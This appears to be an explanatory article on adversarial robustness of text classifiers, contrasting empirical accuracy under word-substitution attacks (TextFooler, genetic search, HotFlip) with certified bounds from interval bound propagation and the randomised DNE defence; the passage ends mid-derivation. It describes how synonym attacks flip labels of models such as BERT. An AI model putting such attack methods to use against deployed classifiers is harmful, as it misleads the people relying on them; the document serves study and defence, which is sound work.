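# Empirical robust accuracy versus certified guarantees

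## Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, although a person would still read it correctly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early demonstrations to 2004, when researchers fooled simple spam filters, and to 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks. Research on defences has since split into empirical and certified approaches. An empirical defence makes a model harder to fool, as shown by tests in which attacks mostly fail. A certified defence has a mathematical proof that, for some share of inputs, no permitted alteration can change the prediction. Empirical defences often score higher, but whether a higher tested score is worth more than a lower proven one depends on what each score measures.

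*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that tries to change a text classifier's label by replacing words with near-synonyms. In one example, a film review contained the line "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" left the review just as negative, but a neural network trained to sort reviews into positive and negative gave the two versions opposite labels. To find such replacements, TextFooler deletes the words of a review one at a time and measures how much each affects the classifier's score. It then tries near-synonyms of the same part of speech, starting with the most influential word, and stops when the label flips. On IMDB, a standard collection of long film reviews, the attack reduced the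 accuracy of a convolutional network (CNN) from 89.2% to 0.0%, changing 3.5% of the words on average. The accuracy of BERT, a larger pretrained language model, fell from 90.9% to 13.6%.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what attacks the claim covers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) break the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They point out that without one, a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, a claim of robustness against an attacker with no limits is false because that attacker could rewrite the review.

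In word substitution, the attacker's goal is any wrong label. The attacker may replace each word with any member of its synonym set or leave it alone, independently at every position. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, drew each set from the word's eight nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart, and dropped substitutes that were too unlikely in context according to a language model. In one of their examples, replacing only "found" with "discovered" in a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" changed a normally trained network's label from negative to positive.

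Making the model treat a word and its synonyms as one word fails because synonyms link into long chains. When Jia and colleagues followed these links from neighbour to neighbour, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The threat model also assumes that a substitute leaves the correct label unchanged, but the evidence on this conflicts. Human judges in the TextFooler study agreed on the label of original and altered reviews 92% of the time, and rated their similarity at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, combined human ratings of individual substitutions with a probabilistic analysis and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. A review's verdict can stay the same when its meaning changes, which explains part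 of the gap, but probably not all of it. Some of the failures counted under this threat model may therefore be sensible responses to a changed sentence. This affects both tested and proven scores when they use the same synonym sets.

### Why nobody can compute robust accuracy directly

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly in every version the threat model allows. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ test inputs, $y_i$ for its correct label, and $B(x_i)$ for the set of all allowed versions of $x_i$, the original included. Then

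$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,f(\tilde{x}) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \tilde{x} \in B(x_i)\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. One bad version is enough to lose the input, however many good versions surround it.

The set $B(x_i)$ is enormous because the choices at each position multiply. A review with 103 replaceable words and only one synonym for each has $2^{103}$ versions, or about $10^{31}$. Jia and colleagues report a median of about $10^{31}$ versions for IMDB reviews, and $10^{271}$ for their largest review. A computer that checked a billion versions a second would need about 300 trillion years for the median review.

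More sophisticated exact methods exist, but they do not scale to large networks. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of certified defences, that exactly verifying a neural network against small numerical changes to its input is NP-complete, so no known algorithm keeps the running time manageable as networks grow. Researchers therefore estimate upper and lower bounds on the true robust accuracy.

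### A ceiling from attacks and a floor from proofs

An attack tests only a tiny part of $B(x_i)$. If it finds a version of the input that the model misclassifies, the input is not robust. If it finds none, the input may be robust, or the attack may have missed a misclassified version. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs still classified correctly after a particular attack has searched, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

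Most practical proofs err in the opposite direction. Instead of checking the versions one by one, the method computes a larger, simpler region that is sure to contain every output the model could give on them. If the whole region corresponds to the correct label, then so does every allowed version. If part of it does not, Li and colleagues observe, either the input is fragile or the region was too loose, and the method cannot tell which. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs with a successful proof, is therefore a lower bound. Putting the measures in order gives

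$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{robust} \;\le\; \text{under attack} \;\le\; \text{clean}$$

Suppose a test set holds ten sentences, and an attack and a proof method each go through all of them.

| Sentences | Unaltered | After the attack | Proof found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | correct | still correct | yes |
| 6 | correct | still correct | no |
| 7 and 8 | correct | label flipped | no |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | no |

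Clean accuracy is 80%, accuracy under attack is 60% and certified accuracy is 50%, so robust accuracy lies between 50% and 60%. The gap is due to sentence 6, which withstood the attack but was not certified. A stronger attack might break it and lower the upper bound to 50%, or a tighter proof might certify it and raise the lower bound to 60%.

Without the proofs, the upper bound on robust accuracy is still 60%, but the lower bound drops to zero, because a better attack could break any of the six surviving sentences. Every uncertified defence is in this position. Its true robustness may well be close to its accuracy under attack, but that accuracy alone doesn't prove it.

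Jia and colleagues measured upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy using 1,000 IMDB reviews. For the upper bound they attacked with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly mutates and combines them. For the lower bound they used interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for every value through a network to bound its output. A CNN trained with IBP scored 74.2% certified and 75.0% under attack, so its robust accuracy on those reviews is known to within a point. For film reviews in general, sampling error adds two or three points either way. The same network trained on reviews with randomly substituted words scored 0.3% certified and 35.2% under attack. Its robust accuracy could be anywhere in between, because IBP bounds are usually loose for networks that were not trained with them, and a stronger attack might have pushed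 the 35.2% lower. IBP training narrowed the gap but reduced clean accuracy to 81%, against 89% for a normally trained network.

The ordering also provides a check on the proof. If an attack within the threat model pushes accuracy below the certified figure, the proof or its code is wrong. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), a paper on certified image classifiers, runs this test with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and finds accuracy under attack above certified accuracy at every attack strength. Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample inside the certified region refutes a certificate but not an empirical score, because a score of 60% already allows for failures.

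Published papers sometimes label accuracy under attack as certified accuracy. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB for a method that limits how sharply a network's output can change. In its results table, 84.3% is the accuracy under the PSO attack. The same network scored 76.8% under another attack, PWWS, so 84.3% cannot be a proven lower bound on accuracy that covers both attacks' substitutions.

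The follow-up, *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), makes the same mistake with its figure of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a question dataset for topic classification. This is also a score under PSO, and it counts only inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network's clean accuracy was 63.3%, so 90.7% of that is roughly 57% of all test inputs. Both papers prove bounds on how far an output can move, but their headline percentages are not the share of inputs those bounds cover.

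### What the attacker knows, and where chance comes in

The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, parameters and defence. A query-only attacker, usually called a black-box attacker, can submit inputs and read the outputs but cannot see inside the system. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, for instance the architecture but not the parameters.

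NIST also divides query-only attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the model's confidence, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the final label. TextFooler, a score-based attack, needed an average of 524 queries per review against the IMDB CNN. A limit on queries can therefore change the measured result, which is why *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the query budget among the assumptions an evaluation must state.

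Accuracy under attack depends on what the attacker knew and how hard the attacker tried. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows the whole design. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every query-only one, but the reverse does not hold. A deterministic certificate does not depend on the attacker, since it covers every allowed version of the input, however an attacker might find it.

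They do let the defender keep one relevant secret, the random numbers drawn fresh for each prediction, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A deterministic defence always gives the same input the same label. A randomised defence adds chance to the input or the model at prediction time, so the same review may be labelled positive on one run and negative on the next. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) formally describes such a classifier as assigning each input a probability distribution over labels.

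"Correct" needs a more careful definition when a classifier is randomised, because the same input can be classified correctly on one draw and wrongly on another. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) has the attacker submit altered inputs to the running classifier and counts how many succeed. The usual success rate against a deterministic model is a special case of this measure. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that the robust accuracy of a randomised image classifier falls as the attacker gets more attempts.

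A randomised defence can still be certified. Randomised smoothing predicts the label that is most probable over all the random draws. That label is in principle fixed, so theorems can apply to it. In practice, the system estimates the probabilities from a finite number of draws, so the certificate holds at a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Other randomised defences offer no certificate, and the only evidence for their robustness is their accuracy under attack.

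Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) is one such uncertified defence. It trains and predicts on random mixtures of a word's vector with those of its synonyms. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced DNE in *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* and tested it against IBP. They concede that DNE, unlike IBP, provides no certified lower bound, but they still recommend it because it "achieves much better accuracy on both clean and adversarial data" than IBP.

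## How interval bound propagation proves robustness to word substitution

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y lies between 3 and 5, then x + y lies between 4 and 7. Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies this reasoning to every operation in a neural network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues used it to train provably robust image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), and a year later Jia and colleagues adapted it to word substitution. For each review, their method calculates a range that contains the network's score on every version that the allowed substitutions can produce.

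### A box around each word's synonyms

A text classifier first converts each word to a vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses near one another. A word and its synonyms are therefore a handful of separate points. IBP can only start from ranges, as *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) points out, so Jia and colleagues enclose the points in the smallest box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Write $S(x,i)$ for the synonym set at position $i$ of review $x$, the original word included, and $\phi(w)_j$ for the $j$-th number in the vector of word $w$. The box has the limits

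$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j$$

IBP gives each position in the review its own box. The attacker chooses independently at each position, so any altered review lies inside these boxes. This avoids the combinatorial explosion because the boxes take only twice as many numbers to store as the review itself, however many versions the review has.

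### Passing the boxes through the network

Each layer of the network takes ranges for its inputs and produces ranges for its outputs. If the input ranges contain every value an attacker could cause, the output ranges do too, so the guarantee carries over from layer to layer. Four rules cover the usual operations.

An affine layer computes weighted sums plus a constant, $z = a^\top x + b$. Here it is convenient to describe each input range by its centre $\mu = (\ell + u)/2$ and its radius $r = (u - \ell)/2$. The output range then has

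$$\text{centre} = a^\top \mu + b, \qquad \text{radius} = |a|^\top r$$

where $|a|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. Input $j$ can move the output by at most $|a_j| r_j$ in either direction, and the extremes occur when all the inputs push the same way.

A monotone activation function never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both ends of the range. ReLU, the most common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the range from −2 to 3 into the range from 0 to 3.

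Jia and colleagues added the other two rules for networks that process language. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes text word by word and multiplies some of its values together to control how much it carries forward. The smallest and largest products of two ranges occur at their endpoints, so the rule computes the four endpoint products and keeps the smallest and largest. For the ranges −1 to 2 and 3 to 4, the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the resulting range is −4 to 8.

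Softmax converts a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Attention layers use it to weight some words more than others. The share of item $c$ is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

$$u_c^{\text{share}} = \frac{\exp(u_c)}{\exp(u_c) + \sum_{j \neq c} \exp(\ell_j)}$$

Swapping the upper and lower limits gives the smallest share.

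For a sentiment classifier, IBP ends with a range for a single score, where a positive score means a positive review. It certifies a positive review if the lower limit is above zero, and a negative review if the upper limit is below zero. With more than two labels, it compares the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of each other label. Gowal and colleagues tighten this comparison by merging the subtraction of one score from another into the final affine layer, which bounds the difference between the two scores directly. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

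The same limits also bound the loss, which training tries to reduce. The loss is highest when the correct label's score is at its lower limit and the other labels' scores are at their upper limits.

### A robust prediction that IBP cannot certify

Suppose a review consists of one word with the vector (1, 0), and its only synonym has the vector (0, 1). The network computes the score $1.5 - x_1 - x_2$. Both words score 0.5, so the prediction is positive either way and therefore robust.

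The smallest box around the two points runs from 0 to 1 on each coordinate, so its centre is (0.5, 0.5) and its radius is 0.5. By the affine rule, the score has centre 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. The lower limit comes from the corner (1, 1), which is not the vector of either word. Because −0.5 is below zero, IBP cannot certify the review, even though no attack could succeed.

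The box is loose here because the two points lie on a diagonal. Suppose the network first replaces each vector with $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$ and applies ReLU. The two words move to (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the smallest box around them has zero width in the first coordinate. The score is now 1.5 minus the first coordinate, which equals 0.5 everywhere in the box, so IBP certifies the review.

Jia and colleagues put a trainable layer of this form in front of their networks to transform each pre-trained word vector before the method draws the box. When they removed the layer, or drew the box before the transformation, they could not train a CNN to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set. After IBP training, the layer had narrowed the boxes, relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary, for 78.2% of the words that have synonyms, compared with 54.5% after normal training.

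### Why looseness grows with depth

IBP loses more information inside the network, because after each layer it keeps the range of every value but discards how the values vary together. Suppose two inputs each range from −1 to 1. A first layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and a second layer adds the results. The sum is $2x_1$, which ranges from −2 to 2. IBP gives both intermediate values the range −2 to 2, so it gives their sum the range −4 to 4. The sum could reach 4 only if $x_2$ were both 1 and −1. The next layer would start from this doubled range and add its own error.

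Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, calculate how fast the errors build up. For a stack of linear layers with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$, and inputs that can each move by $\epsilon$, the output radii are

$$\text{exact: } \big|W_L \cdots W_1\big|\,\epsilon\mathbf{1}, \qquad \text{IBP: } |W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\epsilon\mathbf{1}$$

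where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The exact calculation multiplies the matrices first, so positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes absolute values first, and nothing cancels. For two layers with random weights and 500 values between them, the exact radius is on average about 5.6% of the IBP radius, which makes the IBP range about 18 times too wide. With four such layers it is more than 300 times too wide. The ratio worsens exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, and Mao and colleagues observed the same pattern in untrained ReLU networks.

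An LSTM repeats its calculation for every word, so a long review has the same effect as a deep network. Jia and colleagues suspect this is why their LSTM did worse than their other models.

### Training with the bound

Since IBP gives almost useless bounds for an ordinary network, Jia and colleagues train the network to have tight ones. Their objective mixes the normal loss $f$ with the IBP upper bound $u^{\text{final}}$ on the worst-case loss. Over all training examples $z$, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

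$$\sum_{z} \big[(1-\kappa)\, f(z,\theta) + \kappa\, u^{\text{final}}(z,\theta)\big]$$

With $\kappa = 0$ this is normal training. For the IMDB networks, $\kappa$ rose to 0.8, so most of the weight was on the bound. The IBP rules use the same kinds of operations as the network, so the standard training algorithm can reduce the bound the same way it reduces the loss.

If training starts with the full boxes, the bounds are at first very loose and hard to improve. Following Gowal and colleagues, Jia and colleagues therefore start with boxes shrunk to the original word and widen them gradually. In each coordinate they set

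$$\ell_{ij} \leftarrow \phi(x_i)_j - \epsilon\,\big(\phi(x_i)_j - \ell_{ij}\big), \qquad u_{ij} \leftarrow \phi(x_i)_j + \epsilon\,\big(u_{ij} - \phi(x_i)_j\big)$$

and raise $\epsilon$ steadily from 0, where the box is a single point, to 1, where it contains all the synonyms. They compared gradual widening with full boxes from the start for three kinds of network, once with $\kappa$ rising and once with $\kappa$ fixed. Widening gave higher certified accuracy in all six comparisons, but the gain varied from 1 to 22 points.

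IBP's bound is crude, but Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt during training until it becomes tight. Mao and colleagues report that training with IBP consistently gives better results than training with more precise bounds. Earlier work attributes this to the harder optimisation problems that more precise bounds create.

### Results on film reviews

Jia and colleagues trained three kinds of network on IMDB. The bag-of-words model averages the word vectors, so word order has no effect. The CNN processes short runs of words, and the LSTM processes the review in both directions. They compared IBP training with normal training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each review to the training data. Each cell of the table gives accuracy under the genetic attack, then certified accuracy, in percent.

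| Network | Normal training | Data augmentation | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |

With IBP training, empirical robust accuracy and certified accuracy differ by less than two points for every network, so even a perfect attack could not lower the empirical scores much. With data augmentation, the gap is more than 30 points for every network.

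Augmentation worked much better on SNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another and the attacker may change only the second sentence. Random copies cover more of the possible substitutions when a text is short. The augmented bag-of-words model kept 68.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 75.0% for the model trained with IBP. Certified accuracy was still only 7.7% with augmentation, compared with 72.7% with IBP.

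Two experimental choices affect what the certified figures mean. Jia and colleagues used a language model to filter out implausible substitutes only at test time, so the certificates cover fewer changes than the networks were trained to withstand. They also deleted every word missing from the vector space that defines the synonyms. If they had kept these words, a network could have gained certificates by basing its predictions on them, since an attacker could never replace them.

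IBP training also changed the kind of errors that remained. The genetic attack succeeded against the IBP-trained CNN mostly on reviews that the network had originally classified with low confidence. Before the attack, the network had given the correct label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the normally trained CNN. Almost all successful attacks on the IBP-trained network replaced only a couple of words.

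Certificates also take far less time to compute than attacks. Certifying 1,000 reviews with the CNN took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over 3 hours. Training is slower, however, with each pass through the data taking two to four times as long as normal.

### The loss of clean accuracy

The main drawback of the certificates is lower clean accuracy. The IMDB CNN lost eight points, and the SNLI bag-of-words model fell from 83% to 79%. Zhou and colleagues criticize IBP for this loss when they recommend DNE. In 2026, Bouri and colleagues reported almost the same loss for a CNN on IMDB, from 89.7% to 81.7%, and a larger one for a bidirectional LSTM, from 89.1% to 77.6%.

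Their IBP-trained CNN resisted each of three attacks on about 76% of the reviews it had classified correctly beforehand, or about 62% of all reviews. This is well below Jia and colleagues' certified 74.2%, but the two results are compatible because the networks differ. Two of the three attacks also take their substitutes from other dictionaries, so the substitutions can fall outside the boxes that the original certificates cover.

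The lost accuracy comes from underfitting, meaning that the network cannot fit even its training data well. Jia and colleagues' IBP-trained CNN classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, while the normally trained CNN was correct on 89% of unseen reviews. Making the network deeper or wider did not fix the underfitting, but the researchers suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

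Mao and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. Suppose two linear layers combine into a $d \times d$ matrix. IBP is exact only if the terms summed to give each entry all have the same sign, so none cancel. If no weights are zero, this leaves only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the combined matrix free. For $d = 100$, that is 199 signs out of 10,000. As a network moves towards this condition, its bounds get tighter but it can represent fewer patterns.

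In their experiments, IBP training did push networks in this direction. They measured tightness as the ratio of the exact range to the IBP range, so a tightness of 1 means the IBP range is exact. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network had a tightness of 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after IBP training against the same small changes. Adding layers improved the certified fit to the training data up to seven layers and worsened it beyond that. These results are for images, but the arithmetic is the same for text, so the explanation probably holds for Jia and colleagues' CNN too. Newer forms of certified training recover part of the loss by relying less on the IBP bound.

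### Checking every version of a short text

A typical IMDB review has too many possible altered versions to enumerate, but enumeration is possible for short texts and a small number of changes. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, enumerated the versions of single sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The attacker could make at most three changes per sentence, either synonym substitutions or typing errors that replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. No sentence had more than 5,136 versions with synonyms or 1,436,026 with typing errors. Running the network on all of them gives the exact robust accuracy.

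When the number of word changes is limited, a box around all the allowed sentences is larger than necessary, because it also contains sentences with every word changed at once. Huang and colleagues instead use a simplex, a shape with one corner for the original sentence and one for each possible single change. To allow $\delta$ changes, they move each single-change corner $\delta$ times as far from the original. When $\delta = 2$, for example, a sentence with two changes lies halfway between two of the moved corners, so the simplex contains it.

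This method bounds the first layer by evaluating it at the corners of the simplex, then uses ordinary boxes for the later layers. In the earlier two-word example, the simplex is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where the score is always 0.5, so the method would certify the review.

The exact scores show how much an attack can overstate robustness. The attack in the table is HotFlip, a heuristic search for the most damaging changes, which Huang and colleagues also used to generate the examples for adversarial training. All figures are percentages.

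| Allowed changes | Training | Clean | Under HotFlip | Every version checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three typing errors | Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Three typing errors | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Three typing errors | IBP | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Three synonyms | Normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Three synonyms | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Three synonyms | IBP | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

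For typing errors, the adversarially trained network scores slightly higher than the IBP-trained one, both on unaltered sentences and under attack. But the adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy is 25.8%, 49 points below its accuracy under attack and 47 points below the IBP-trained network. HotFlip missed, for example, that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" flipped the label from negative to positive.

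Part of the gap arises because the network was trained and tested against the same attack. But HotFlip also overstated the robustness of the normally trained network by 26 points, so it was too weak for this many versions.

For synonyms the gap was only about two points. IBP still had higher exact robust accuracy (76.5% versus 74.6%), but its clean accuracy was more than three points lower. For someone who expects few attacks, the adversarially trained network might be the better choice here. Huang and colleagues observe that the gap between attack and exhaustive check is larger when there are more versions to search. IMDB reviews have vastly more versions than these sentences, so accuracy under a similar attack is less reliable there, although a stronger attack would partly compensate.

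Huang and colleagues also repeated the synonym tests with counter-fitted word vectors, which place synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. This shrinks the simplex, and the number of sentences that IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2%. They tested only shallow networks and expected the bounds to be looser in deeper ones.

### Long texts, and models that always give the same answer

In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) study IBP on texts of no fixed length, using recurrent models, which read one word at a time and update a fixed-size state. IBP can bound this state with a constant amount of computation per word, but the bounds stay useful only if errors do not multiply from one word to the next.

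Whether they multiply depends on how the model updates its state. In Mamba, a recent recurrent design, each number in the state is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 before new input arrives. Boxes can follow this update without further loss from step to step. Other models rotate their state, and a rotated box needs a bigger upright box around it. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, each step rotates a two-number state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its size. If the input varies by $\epsilon$, the true state never moves more than $4.7\epsilon$ from zero. IBP replaces the negative weight in the rotation with a positive one, so its box grows by a factor of about 1.2 at every step, and after 50 steps its radius exceeds $22{,}000\epsilon$.

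LSTMs and the similar gated recurrent units (GRUs) have a related problem, because their boxes can expand while the true states converge. In normally trained versions of both, IBP could not certify even a tiny change to a single word 128 or more words before the end. Length alone does not always prevent certification, however. Jia and colleagues had trained an LSTM on the artificial task of telling whether the first and last words of a sequence match while an attacker replaces everything in between. They certified 100% of the test cases, though the sequences had at most ten words.

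Xie and Alanwar also trained seven kinds of model with IBP on IMDB reviews under synonym substitution. The LSTM and the GRU predicted the same label for every review. No substitution could change their output, so every correct prediction was certified. Both models therefore had the same clean and certified accuracy, 47.4%, which was the share of test reviews with that label.

The Mamba models in the same experiment averaged 47.6% certified accuracy and 61.7% clean accuracy, so judged by certified accuracy alone, they would be level with a model that ignores its input. One of the three Mamba runs gave almost every input the same label. Models may learn to do this because it is an easy way to reduce the worst-case loss when the bounds are too loose to reduce it otherwise.

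The other results were also weaker than Jia and colleagues'. Xie and Alanwar's CNN had a clean accuracy of 82.3%, an accuracy under attack of 67.7% and a certified accuracy of 52.8%, compared with Jia and colleagues' certified accuracy of 74.2% in 2019. Xie and Alanwar's models trained without IBP had at most 0.3% certified accuracy but kept 45% to 63% accuracy under attack.

Mamba's certificates also covered fewer reviews when neutral text preceded the review and the attacker could change that text too. Coverage fell from 47.6% of reviews without the extra text to 18.0% after 4,096 words of it, and to 3.8% as its length approached infinity. The training reviews had at most 512 words. Training could reduce the worst-case loss on them by making parts of Mamba's state change very slowly, so that the uncertainty built up only in longer texts.

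Much of this depended on how the models were trained. In a second study, Xie and Alanwar widened the boxes steadily during training, as Jia and colleagues had done. With this change alone, Mamba kept 78.5% of its certificates in the limit of endless text. For a simplified relative of the GRU, they also added a loss term covering any number of repetitions of the preceding text and limited how slowly the state could change. This model reached 83.7% clean accuracy, and 72.2% of reviews had certificates that held for every number of repetitions. But after about 4,000 words of other text, it retained no detectable trace of an earlier review.

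## How the randomised defence works and why it gives no bound

IBP proves robustness by enclosing every possible substitution in boxes, and it loses accuracy partly because the boxes also enclose much that is not a substitution. DNE uses a tighter region around each word, but during training and prediction it only samples random points from that region and does not check the points in between.

### A tighter region than the box

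DNE's region for a word is the convex hull of the vectors in its synonym set. This is the smallest region that contains all the vectors and every straight line between two of its own points. In two dimensions it has the outline of a rubber band stretched around the vectors. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of them:

$$\nu = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_j\,\phi(w_j), \qquad \beta_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_j = 1$$

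Here $w_1, \dots, w_m$ are the original word and its synonyms, $\phi(w_j)$ is the vector of word $w_j$, and $\beta_j$ is its weight in the mixture.

Suppose "funny" has the vector (3, 1) and its two synonyms, "amusing" and "comical", have the vectors (1, 3) and (1, 1). With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture is

$$0.5\,(3,1) + 0.3\,(1,3) + 0.2\,(1,1) = (2.0,\ 1.6)$$

The hull is the triangle with the three words at its corners. The smallest box around them runs from 1 to 3 on each coordinate and has twice the triangle's area. If "tragic" had the vector (2.8, 2.6), it would be inside the box but well outside the triangle. A network trained on the box would have to classify "funny" and "tragic" the same way.

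The difference is much larger with real word vectors, which have 300 numbers each in DNE's experiments. The hull of a word and eight synonyms has at most eight dimensions, while the box around them normally extends in all 300. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* that the unnecessary volume in the box can grow exponentially with the dimension of the vectors.

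Zhou and colleagues attribute IBP's loss of clean accuracy to the irrelevant words in these loose regions. That is probably only part of the cause, since IBP also loses precision in every later layer. IBP needs boxes because it has to carry a whole region through the network, and a hull soon becomes too complicated to track. DNE runs the network on one point at a time, so it can use the hull with any architecture, including BERT.

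### Random mixtures

To choose the weights, DNE draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random positive numbers that add up to 1. The distribution has one parameter $\alpha_j$ for each word, and the expected weight of a word is its share of the total:

$$(\beta_1, \dots, \beta_m) \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\beta_j] = \frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

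The size of the parameters determines how evenly a typical draw mixes the words. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, describes the two extremes. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, one word gets all the weight, and the draw is an ordinary substitution. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, every draw becomes the plain average of all the vectors.

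At $\alpha = 1$, every mixture is equally likely. With nine words, the largest weight averages 0.31, so a typical draw resembles no single word. The chance that a particular word gets more than 0.9 of the weight is one in 100 million. But an attacker can only submit actual words, which are corners of the hull.

### Synonyms of synonyms

At prediction time, DNE receives a review that an attacker may have altered. If the attacker has replaced "funny" with "comical", DNE samples from the hull of "comical" and its synonyms, which might include "absurd", a word that is not on the list for "funny". A network trained only on mixtures from the "funny" hull would not have learned to handle such samples in that review.

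DNE therefore trains on a wider hull, which contains the word, its synonyms and the synonyms of those synonyms. This wider hull contains any hull that DNE might sample from after a substitution. At prediction, DNE uses the ordinary hull of whatever word it receives.

The wider hull also includes words that are further from the original meaning. To limit their effect, Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.0 for direct synonyms and 0.5 for the outer words, so each outer word has half the expected weight of a direct synonym. But the outer words can still dominate if there are many of them. If every word had eight synonyms and no lists overlapped, the 64 outer words would together receive 78% of the expected weight. Real lists overlap, so the actual share is lower.

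In the 2020 version, Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of this on IMDB by raising the relative weight of each outer word from 0.02 to 0.5, with $\alpha = 1.0$ for direct synonyms. Accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 75.6% to 78.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.6%. DNE also has a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, although its designers can adjust it with one number.

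### Training on the worst mixtures a search can find

Training starts with a random mixture at every position, which gives what Zhou and colleagues call a virtual sentence, $\tilde{x}$. The network learns to give virtual sentences the label $y$ of the original by maximising

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\log p(y \mid \tilde{x})\big]$$

where $p(y \mid \tilde{x})$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This is an average over random mixtures, so a rare but disastrous mixture has little effect on it.

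DNE therefore adds adversarial training. From each virtual sentence, it searches for mixtures that make the correct label less probable. Changing the weights directly could make them negative or break the rule that they add up to 1. DNE instead writes them as $\beta = \text{softmax}(\eta)$, where the entries of $\eta$ can be any numbers, and repeatedly updates

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \epsilon\, \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})}{\partial \eta}$$

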